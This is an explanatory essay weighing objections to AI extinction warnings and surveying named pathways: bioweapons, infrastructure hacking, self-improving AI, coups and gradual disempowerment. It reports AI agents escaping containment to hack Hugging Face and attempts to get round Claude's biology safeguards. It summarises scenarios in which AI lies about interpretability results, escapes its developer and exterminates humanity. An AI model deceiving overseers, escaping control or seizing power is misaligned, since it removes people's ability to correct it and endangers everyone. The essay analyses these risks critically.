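# Is the existential risk from AI overstated? The objections, the replies and the evidence on misuse

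## What do critics mean when they call AI risk claims vague or alarmist?

Some people who build artificial intelligence believe it could cause human extinction or a lesser disaster. Other computer scientists, along with many journalists and politicians, think such warnings overstate the danger. The dispute predates chatbots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for worrying about AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026.

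On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

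Both men were talking about future systems. Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models is low, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. International Business Times Australia's *(VIDEO) Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, and that the worst they could do is hack into something and damage infrastructure. It also reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

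When pressed to say how humanity would end, Coxon suggested "synthesizing a new virus" or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. GZERO Media, which quoted the answer, called the whole argument vague. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he said that people already connect ChatGPT to their light bulbs and asked the audience to imagine it refusing to turn on the light. The complaint has a basis, because these examples, as he gave them, don't include the steps that would lead from a virus, a blackout or a light that won't turn on to the death of eight billion people.

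Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, also called the post vague, but she meant that it lacked specifics such as screenshots, emails, a project that someone could shut down, or a case of managers ignoring a warning. Coxon could have met her demand without meeting GZERO's, because proof that a company cut corners doesn't explain how AI would kill anyone. He had no such proof about Anthropic, his last employer. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors.

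### The terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A virus that killed everyone is the clearest example, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, even if it killed no one. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large-scale harm that humanity would survive, such as an engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people.

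*Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause with the help of AI, as when an extortion gang has a model write the code that locks a hospital's computers. *Loss of control* is harm from AI systems that act against their operators' intentions and that nobody can stop in time. An example would be a program that spread to outside machines faster than engineers could delete it, and crashed them. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, such as a single system that outdid the best biologists, generals and programmers at their own work.

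A *pathway* is a stated chain of steps from an AI capability, through an actor or system, to a harm. For example, a model could produce instructions for making a virus more infectious, and a trained biologist could follow them in a laboratory and release the virus. Critics can dispute each step. The claim "AI could kill us all" is not a pathway because it includes no steps between AI and the harm.

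Misuse and loss of control differ in who or what does the harm, while "existential" and "catastrophic" describe how bad it gets, so either kind of risk can be catastrophic or existential. A terrorist might ask a model for Coxon's virus, or a much smarter AI might trick a person into building and releasing it, as Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Evidence that today's chatbots are poor laboratory assistants gives strong reason to doubt that the terrorist's plan would work this year, but much less reason to doubt Larsen's scenario, which assumes a system that does not yet exist.

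### Five charges in one word

"Alarmist" is shorthand for at least five complaints:

1. The speaker names no mechanism by which AI would do harm on the scale claimed.
2. Nothing could refute the claim.
3. The stated probability is too high, or is not a meaningful number at all.
4. Past panics about technology, and the speakers' own motives, count against the warning.
5. Talk of extinction diverts attention from harms that AI already causes.

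Describing a pathway to catastrophe answers the complaint that AI risk claims lack a mechanism, but it doesn't necessarily make them falsifiable. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they do not turn into something like religious arguments. A detailed scenario can be compatible with anything that happens next, whereas a forecast with a date can turn out wrong even if it gives no details. Coxon's remark about the end of 2027 is close to such a forecast, but because he said "could", the date could pass without proving him wrong. To satisfy Khlaaf, a defender of these claims would have to say beforehand which observations would lower their confidence.

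The two complaints can conflict. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that the details of an extinction don't matter, because an AI that kept improving itself would find methods humans can't imagine. If he is right, the lack of a mechanism isn't a flaw in the argument, but a claim about unimaginable methods is harder to check than a claim about a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, called the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He would allow it in a debate, but he wants legislation to rest on a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

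Some critics say that probability estimates of AI risk are too high and others that they are meaningless, but the same number cannot be both. GZERO Media called the danger exaggerated and advised its readers to keep saving for retirement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to using a number at all. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he would not give a percentage, according to International Business Times Australia's *(VIDEO) Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He said a fixed figure makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice" when it depends on what companies and governments choose to do. A person can therefore share the fear and still reject the figure. Critics who think a figure is too high should offer a lower one with reasons, while those who think it is meaningless need to hear how Hubinger,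 or anyone else, arrived at it.

Some critics compare AI warnings to past scares or question the motives behind them. GZERO Media recalled the scares over printing, radio and television, and pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI, both moving towards stock-market listings, benefit when the public thinks their products are all-powerful. President Trump wrote that the people warning about AI are the ones who said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years, in a post quoted in RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, AI boosters suspect that Coxon's exit was part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies.

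The evidence on Coxon's own motives is mixed. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, though RadarOnline reports that he still holds equity in OpenAI. Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety helped arrange his interviews, although he told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, which relays the Pirate Wires investigation, notes that it does not challenge his claims about risk. An organised publicity campaign would be a reason to doubt his candour about publicity, but it would have very little bearing on whether his claims about viruses and self-improving software are true.

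Unlike the other complaints, the charge of distraction could be fair even if every warning were true. Jack Stilgoe of University College London argues in Prospect that regulating around "a future fantasy" means overlooking where power lies now and neglecting the technology already in use. Prospect itself says the real counter-argument concerns how the debate is framed, not numbers or probabilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, arguing that a decade of doom predictions has made the leading companies richer because venture capitalists invest billions more after each one.

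These are causal claims about attention, money and law. A record of what legislators and investors did after each wave of alarm, and of whether rules against present harms stalled as a result, would help test them. A better account of how AI could cause catastrophe would not. The record might support the claims or count against them. For example, within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, where they could look for ordinary failures as readily as for apocalyptic ones.

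### From one sentence to a season of incidents

Critics demanded a mechanism almost immediately after the best-known warning. In March 2023 more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In late May a group that included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a 22-word statement on the Center for AI Safety's website. The signatories urged the world to make preventing extinction by AI "a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as other society-wide dangers. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that Marcus signed the letter but not the statement.

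That same week, a professor of AI objected in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that the signatories had given no tangible scenario for extinction. The professor also went through the eight categories of risk on the Center's website, which ranged from manipulation of the news to oppressive regimes, and found only one, weapons, that might plausibly end the species. Even there, the main worry seemed to be chemical weapons, which the professor pointed out are already illegal. That last point is weak, since a ban does not stop people who ignore it, but the rest of the objection was fair. Altman had been no more specific two weeks earlier, when senators asked him twice for his worst case and he spoke of "significant harm to the world".

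By 2025, defenders of the risk claims had written about them at length. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives both a general argument and a story of how AI might cause human extinction. Marcus considers it the best attempt he has seen but finds the part about extinction weak and unconvincing. Larsen contributed to two reports with dated scenarios, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Scripps News remarks that even his most hopeful scenario ends with machines taking over at "some vague juncture".

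In March 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic was privately telling officials that its unreleased model Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository for AI models. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that several other organisations had similar incidents within about a year. Forlini thinks Coxon's thread spread so much further than earlier warnings partly because the Hugging Face attack had given people an example.

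In the same week that Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models. It described five cases in which foreign scientists tried to get round Claude's safeguards on gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen to make it deadlier or more infectious. Mother Jones' *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels* (2026), whose writer trained in molecular biology, explains that the scientists' motives may not have been sinister and that such work can also serve vaccine development. A GZERO Media article that accuses AI leaders of exaggeration gave a starker account, saying that military researchers had tried to use the AI "to create bioweapons".

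### Critics who reject only extinction

Many critics of extinction claims still take smaller AI disasters seriously. GZERO Media expects crises from rogue AIs and from people who use AI for bad ends, fears a "cyberpocalypse" as hackers exploit ageing code, and wants regulation. It calls these "crisis risks", events that could cause panic or even loss of life but would not end civilisation. This division does not account well for an engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people, which would not end civilisation but would be far worse than "panic, even loss of life" suggests. Most of the argument about misuse concerns disasters in this middle range.

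Marcus has held a similar position since 2023. That year he sketched a pathway in which someone uses AI to manipulate markets, the United States blames Russia, and the quarrel escalates to nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he said in Briefly News' *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. Three years later, unlike critics who see the warnings only as salesmanship, he accepts that at least some companies sincerely believe them. But he denies that anyone has shown how a motive plus superintelligence would lead to every human's death.

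Other sceptics concede less. Prospect lists help with bioweapons among the real dangers but adds that this could be hard to do in practice. Xing is more doubtful about the biological route. He says that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, and that regulation, policing and control of supply chains keep the weapons rare. His objection applies to catastrophic misuse as well as extinction, so a defender cannot answer it by warning of catastrophe instead of extinction.

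Coxon and GZERO Media are closer in their views of present models than their language suggests. Both expect serious damage from hacking but don't expect today's systems to end humanity. They disagree about what more capable systems could do. Marcus thinks superintelligence will presumably exist one day, but he disagrees with Coxon about whether it would want to wipe out humanity and how it could.

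## Must a warning say how the catastrophe would happen?

Marcus wrote in September 2026 that even if machines were superintelligent, trying to take over the world and impossible to unplug, somebody would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence lead to the annihilation of the whole species. He said he had never seen anyone do it "with nuance and sophistication". He argues that people who predict extinction imagine a war between humans and machines but seem to know nothing about how war works. He doesn't think the subject is silly, though, and when Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out and the New York Times likened it to Scientology, he advised readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* neither to panic nor to dismiss it.

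Ian Bremmer, the founder of GZERO Media, calls the argument vague partly because no current AI system is better than most humans at most tasks. Unlike Marcus, who doubts what a dangerous AI could do, Bremmer is questioning when one might exist. He would like people who trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of doom, to warn about biological weapons and cyberattacks instead.

The professor who wrote in Freethink in 2023 also objected that the extinction statement left readers with "a generic sense of alarm, without any possible actions we can take", and said that those who claim there is a danger bear the burden of spelling it out. A government that fears an engineered virus can stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines, and one that fears attacks on the power grid can pay for better software and spare transformers. A government told only that AI might kill everyone has no reason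 to choose either set of measures.

Some defenders of the warnings deny that they need to say how a catastrophe would happen. Others say that it could happen in too many ways for them to pick one, or that naming one would mislead people or put them in danger.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky replies that you can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, and he uses chess as his example. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay that long predates the book, he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a highly intelligent player if you can't predict his moves. Yudkowsky could only guess the best move he himself could find, and he would guess the same one for a lesser grandmaster. His belief in Kasparov's intelligence instead leads him to a prediction about the result of the game. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*,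 a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with the chess program Stockfish 17. Anyone who could predict all its moves would have to play at least as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will beat them. By the same reasoning, as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

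Yudkowsky has also compared the problem to sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. People could build the machine and still be surprised when cold air came out, because they wouldn't know the law relating temperature and pressure. If a superintelligence used laws or weaknesses that humans haven't discovered, nobody today could describe its method.

The logic is sound, since people often know how a process will end without knowing its steps. As a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* points out, nobody can predict each toss of a coin, but over many tosses about half will come up heads. The commenter wanted to show that unpredictable steps are no sign of intelligence. In this example, confidence about the outcome comes from a simple mathematical model that has matched an enormous number of tosses.

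In chess, the results of past games can be used to predict how well a player will score without predicting the moves. The Elo system turns these results into ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the game points is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 91% for a 400-point lead and about 99% for an 800-point lead. This works because players have met many times under the same rules, so a rating earned against some opponents predicts results against others.

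No AI has a record of contests against humanity, but there is evidence that models skilled in one area tend to be skilled in others. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made this case in autumn 2026 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, thinks the danger is overblown. Alexander says the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores, from grammar to software engineering. In 2022, after Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 failed to add one trophy to two, Alexander correctly predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes.

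This is good evidence that the next model will do better than the last on most tasks that people can score, but much weaker evidence that some later model would defeat everyone on Earth. A benchmark has no opponent who can change the rules, cut the power or call for help. Present models are better at some things than others, but Alexander argues that if they keep improving, they will eventually pass humans even at the things they do worst. He accepts that improvement will level off at some point but sees no reason why it should do so just short of human ability. Even if he is right, superior skill might not be enough for an AI to defeat everyone.

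*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how AlphaZero decisively beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after DeepMind had trained it for less than 24 hours without any human games. The post suggests that AlphaZero could beat all of humanity playing together, but concludes that superintelligence is not omnipotence. Chess players start with equal forces, and an ordinary club player will beat any chess program if enough of its pieces are removed first. People can find out how many by playing. In a conflict with AI, humans would start with the armies, factories and power stations, while the AI would start with whatever access people had given it or it had stolen, and nobody knows how large a handicap its intelligence could overcome.

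A defender can at least say that the AI wouldn't need to be perfect. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes drawn chess positions that engines score as wins because they misjudge a material advantage. Stockfish still crushes any human, so the paper concludes that AI could take over without being better than us at every task. This answers the objection that a model which fails at some simple puzzle can't be dangerous, but leaves open the matter of unequal forces.

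The chess analogy also doesn't show that an AI that won would kill everyone. In chess, the rules make one side's victory the other's defeat. The page about Stockfish claims only that a smart enough AI will reach its destination, which it might do while leaving people alive. A defender has to argue separately that the AI's goals would be incompatible with human survival. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier complains that the book has "premises that aren't fully explained", and the chess analogy can't supply a missing premise about what an AI would want.

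### Many routes to the same end

If a critic proves that no engineered virus could kill everyone, a defender can answer that the virus was only an example. Engineers represent this kind of reasoning with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to its possible causes. In the tree, "or" joins events when any one of them would be enough, and "and" joins events that must all happen. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew such a tree for superintelligence in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017). Kaj Sotala argued in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) that disaster could happen in several ways. For example, an AI might escape confinement, or its owners might release it for profit.

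As a hypothetical example, if there are five independent routes to a disaster and each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Completely refuting one route lowers that only to about 7.8%. By contrast, each uncertain step that a single route requires makes that route less likely. If a route has five steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole route has about a 33% chance. If each step is 50% likely, the chance is about 3%.

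But the routes to extinction by a hostile superintelligence aren't independent, because they all require a hostile superintelligence to exist. Suppose the chance of that is 10%, and that it would then have five routes, each with a 50% chance of succeeding independently of the others. If it exists, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 97%, but the overall chance of extinction is 9.7%, and adding more routes couldn't raise it above 10%.

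The argument from many routes is therefore a fair reply to Marcus, who accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence exists and has a motive to kill, and asks only how it would do so. It doesn't answer someone who doubts that anyone will build such a system or that it would be hostile.

Even in a reply to Marcus, listing many routes to catastrophe helps only if they are likely enough to matter. A thousand routes with a one-in-a-million chance each add up to about 0.1%. Dividing one route into several doesn't raise the total, because counting a virus released in London separately from one released in Tokyo only splits the virus's original probability between them. Each route must also end in the harm that the speaker is warning about. Marcus described a route to nuclear war, but he wasn't willing to tell Briefly News that it would end in extinction.

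Defenders may add that the most likely route to catastrophe is one nobody has thought of. Engineers also have to allow for causes they haven't thought of, but for aircraft or reactors they can check accident records to see how often the cause was unforeseen. No such records exist for superintelligence, so how much to allow for unknown routes is a matter of judgment.

### Why more detail can make a story worse

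*AI 2027* describes a catastrophe in the detail critics ask for. In one of its endings, an AI decides in mid-2030 that the remaining humans are in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with this passage and follows it with a line from Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war. Coxon had named a virus and a hacking spree without saying what would follow, and Bremmer faulted him for being unclear. A defender could understandably conclude from these two responses that no amount of detail will satisfy critics.

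Probability theory gives the defender some support, because a story can never be more probable than a broader claim it implies. "AI kills everyone" would be true whether the AI used the spray or something else. If AI did kill everyone, and four details of the story each had an independent 50% chance of being right in that case, the full story would be one-sixteenth as probable as the plain claim. Showing that the spray couldn't work would remove very little of the risk.

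People tend to find a specific story more believable than a general one, even though added detail makes a story less likely to be true. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Pinker worries about a related mistake. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, quotes him as saying that people judge probabilities by imagining scenarios, so they may fear a science-fiction plot as much as a genuine hazard. If he is right, critics who insist on a vivid ending are asking for detail that would make the warning more persuasive but less likely to be true.

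However, someone who asks for a mechanism usually wants one route that would work, not a prediction that events will follow it. Suppose you tell a neighbour that her house is easy to burgle, and when she asks how, you point out that the kitchen window doesn't lock. A burglary through that window is less probable than a burglary by any means, but the unlocked window is still an excellent reason to believe the house is easy to burgle. Similarly, one extinction story in which every step held up would make the general claim more credible, even if nobody expected it to come true. Marcus says he hasn't seen such a story, and the conjunction rule is not a good reason for defenders of the claim to stop looking for one.

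The rule also applies to the general argument. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI extinction begin with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Leaving out the virus and the drones removes the last steps of the chain. The argument still assumes that someone builds a superintelligence, that its goals conflict with human life, and that people fail to stop it. Each premise may be probable, and one may make another more probable, but the argument needs all three to be true.

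A forecast can be precise without describing a mechanism if it specifies the outcome and the date. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, takes this idea from Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting. The claim that Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis sounds authoritative, but nobody can check it until someone defines the crisis and sets a deadline. A deadline doesn't help with a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to confirm it. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Harford notes that people can observe the smaller losses and perhaps learn something about the larger ones. They could then identify forecasters who consistently overestimate or underestimate the risk, though a government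 would still not know from the forecast which precautions to take, such as buying vaccines or transformers.

### Details too dangerous to publish

There are also good reasons to keep some details secret. A biologist who knew which changes would make a virus deadlier shouldn't publish them to win an argument about AI. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

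The excuse applies to only some of the detail critics want, though. *AI 2027* ends with a scenario that names a type of weapon, a way of spreading it and a plan for the survivors, yet it would be useless to anyone trying to build the weapon. Critics can use an outline like that to argue about whether each step is possible. Marcus's questions about how a war would go, and questions about why an AI would be hostile, can also be answered without explaining how to build a weapon.

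Secrecy also can't be the reason for leaving out a method that humans can't imagine, because nobody can withhold a method they haven't thought of. But a person could consistently say little about terrorists to keep dangerous methods secret, and little about superintelligence because they think it would use methods humans can't imagine.

Outsiders can't tell a warning based on secret evidence from one based on none, so someone independent has to see the evidence. For biology, an outside laboratory could give one group of volunteers a model and another group only the internet, set both a task with a harmless organism that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon, and publish how many in each group succeeded. This would show the public how much the model helped without teaching anyone to make a weapon. The outside evaluators Amodei has proposed could examine unpublished findings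 inside the companies, but their usefulness would depend heavily on who chose them and whether they could publish results that embarrassed the companies. Until someone independent has checked the evidence, outsiders have only the speaker's word and are entitled to give it little weight.

### Which claims need a mechanism

Defenders of the warning don't need to describe a mechanism to show reason for concern. If companies are trying to build something more capable than any human, and people who work there say they don't know how to make it safe, caution is reasonable. That is enough to justify research into the danger and inexpensive safeguards against it.

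A high probability needs more support. The 99% forecast for a chess player with an 800-point rating lead rests on a long record of games. AI has no comparable record, so anyone who claims that extinction is likely has to defend the premises shared by every route to it and show that some of those routes would work. Even if an AI "would think of something", that doesn't establish whether the probability is 5% or 95%.

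The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that policymakers who restrict people because of a forecast have to explain it to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. They think this matters most when the policy is costly. A tipster who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby needn't explain them, because people are free to ignore them. But if Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they say, readers would ask to see the evidence. They also admit that existential risks are necessarily somewhat speculative, and that by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late.

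If waiting for proof could be fatal, a legislature can't demand proof, but it can still ask for reasons that suit each law. A rule that companies must screen orders for synthetic DNA makes sense only if such orders could contribute to a catastrophe. The general concern is enough to justify a rule that admits outside evaluators to AI companies, because the evaluators could look for many kinds of trouble. Coxon has floated a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, according to International Business Times. A ban could work without anyone knowing how the catastrophe would happen, since it would block both familiar and unimagined methods. But it would also heavily burden people who doubt that the danger exists, and they could fairly ask for a better reason than that nobody can imagine what would happen without it.

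Claims about misuse, more than other warnings, need to describe a mechanism. The attacker is a person with limited skill, money and time, so the chess argument gives no reason to assume that the attacker will find a way. To make a dangerous virus, a novice would have to complete a series of tasks. If novices with a present-day chatbot still can't do one indispensable task, and can't get anyone else to do it for them, then the claim that the chatbot would let a novice make the virus is false, however much it helps with the other tasks.

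## Which pathways to catastrophe have been named, and could any cause extinction?

In the best-known misuse pathway, someone uses a chatbot to help cause an epidemic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) counts this among five risks to civilisation from "powerful AI", which he pictures as a distributed collective of super-geniuses. Fortune (2026) noted that he had warned about biological and chemical weapons for years before the essay.

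In his account, someone wants to kill a great many people but doesn't know how. A model teaches them to make and release a pathogen, and the disease spreads faster than health authorities can contain it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Amodei's fear of AI "essentially making everyone a PhD virologist".

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Amodei as worrying that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Most of the doubt is about whether it would be easy. A model can give advice, but somebody still has to do the laboratory work, which takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly.

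Transformer also points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Very few people who have the skill seem to want to use it for an attack. But Amodei is worried about people who already have the motive, and the number of peaceful biologists doesn't tell us how many such people there are.

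An attacker with a working weapon can also fail to spread it. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and might have killed hundreds or thousands if it had released the gas more effectively. But an attacker who uses a contagious disease doesn't have to reach every victim. Covid-19 killed about seven million people, and a deadlier virus that spread as easily could kill many times more.

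Coxon's other example is a hacking spree, which needs no laboratory. A model finds flaws in the software that runs power grids or water plants, an attacker or a rogue AI uses them to shut the plants down, and people die because pumps and refrigerators stay off. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) imagines such an attack in 2040, in which criminals take over household devices, including mirrors and refrigerators, and use them in huge AI-driven networks to overwhelm national power grids and communications.

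Keeping the power off is the least plausible step in this pathway. For deaths to reach the millions, attackers would have to hit many regions at once and stop engineers from restoring service for weeks. That would be a catastrophe, but it is hard to see how it could kill everyone, since hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity.

### An AI that builds better AI

A person can deliberately cause the catastrophe in both of those pathways. In *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with Larsen, Alexander and two others, the danger comes from the AI. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models mainly to do AI research. By early 2026 in the story, they help it make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without them. In January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, triples the pace. Later the pace reaches ten times the ordinary one, and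 OpenBrain creates Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher.

The models become less aligned as they become more capable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On The Adolescence of Technology* describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned, Agent-3 as misaligned but not hostile, and Agent-4 as hostile. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025), the AI then lies about the results of interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, and makes its successors loyal to itself instead of to people. Researchers discover the deception and there is a public outcry. But the evidence of misalignment is uncertain and China is only months behind, so the company must choose between slowing down and continuing to race. The massacre that Pinker quotes comes at the end of the "race" version.

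*AI 2027* doesn't claim that events will certainly go this way. Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. Their forecast for 2025 and 2026 largely extends existing trends, and they consider everything after that much less certain. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything within 2027. They think this could plausibly take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

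That leap is the weakest part of the research scenario. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year, and AI then makes research a hundred times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but the authors point out that this could not go on for long. If human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AI would run out after 18 to 37 days. So besides faster research, the scenario requires that enough improvements remain, before returns diminish, to turn a good research assistant into something that can outwit everyone.

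El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects this step. He argues that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by an AI, that human researchers made every major design advance between 2023 and 2025, and that companies were spending more for smaller gains. If AI were speeding up its own improvement, he says, each gain should have become cheaper. This is a fair argument against the view that the process had already begun. It is much weaker against *AI 2027*, because his evidence ends in November 2025 and in that scenario AI doesn't transform the pace of research until 2027.

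Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story in their book. A model called Sable escapes from the company that made it, acquires money and computers, and secretly causes a plague of cancers. People come to depend on AI for treatment and labour, until the machines can manage without them. El Louadi notes that the book presents the result as certain, whereas *AI 2027* presents a scenario. To prevent such an outcome, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute Yudkowsky founded propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI but let people go on using today's safe applications (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

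Some early steps of these stories have happened. AI companies use models in their own research, and OpenAI's agents escaped containment when they attacked Hugging Face. But breaking into a company's computers falls far short of keeping control of them while everyone else tries to take them back. An AI that meant to replace humanity would also have to keep its chips and power stations running afterwards, so in both stories it needs a workforce of machines before it can do without people. If every step happened, the result would be extinction.

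### A coup that needs few people

A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. The head of a government or an AI company might replace those people with AI systems that obey only him. He might also build secret loyalties into AI that others use, or keep the most powerful systems for hacking and military planning to himself. If he then tried to seize power, too few people could stop him by refusing to help.

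Amodei shares this fear about states, warning that misuse by large actors could end in a global totalitarian regime. He wants strict export controls on advanced hardware and legal limits on AI surveillance. Part of this pathway is already visible, since GZERO Media reports that Anthropic has disclosed China's use of its AI to watch the Uyghur minority. El Louadi considers hostile superintelligence speculative but treats the concentration of computing power as an observed fact, citing a claim that four firms control 90% of it.

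Watching people is much easier than replacing an army, though. A usurper would need machines that could hold streets and buildings against resistance, and he would have to keep other countries from intervening. If he managed both, his rule might be harder to end than any before it. Past tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, when his officers deserted him or when another country defeated him. Machines built to obey him would not desert, and they could serve an heir. To become permanent, however, the regime would have to defeat or absorb every rival state, which a coup in one country would not achieve.

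### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a pathway that involves neither an AI rebellion nor a planned coup. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for more than a century, so most of what the economy produces is for people who earn their money by working to produce it.

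If AI did nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, a company that kept humans in charge would lose business to one that didn't. Wages would fall, and companies would have less reason to make things that ordinary people want. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would no longer depend on its citizens' work, so it would have less reason to listen to them. AI would also produce more of the culture that shapes what people want and how they vote. Each change would make the others harder to reverse, because the companies that gained from automation could use their money to influence law and public opinion.

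In the milder version, people stay comfortable but no longer decide anything important. In the harsher version, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford to live. The paper quotes Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, who expects such an economy would kill people off through pollution, resource depletion or war. Even the milder version could be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

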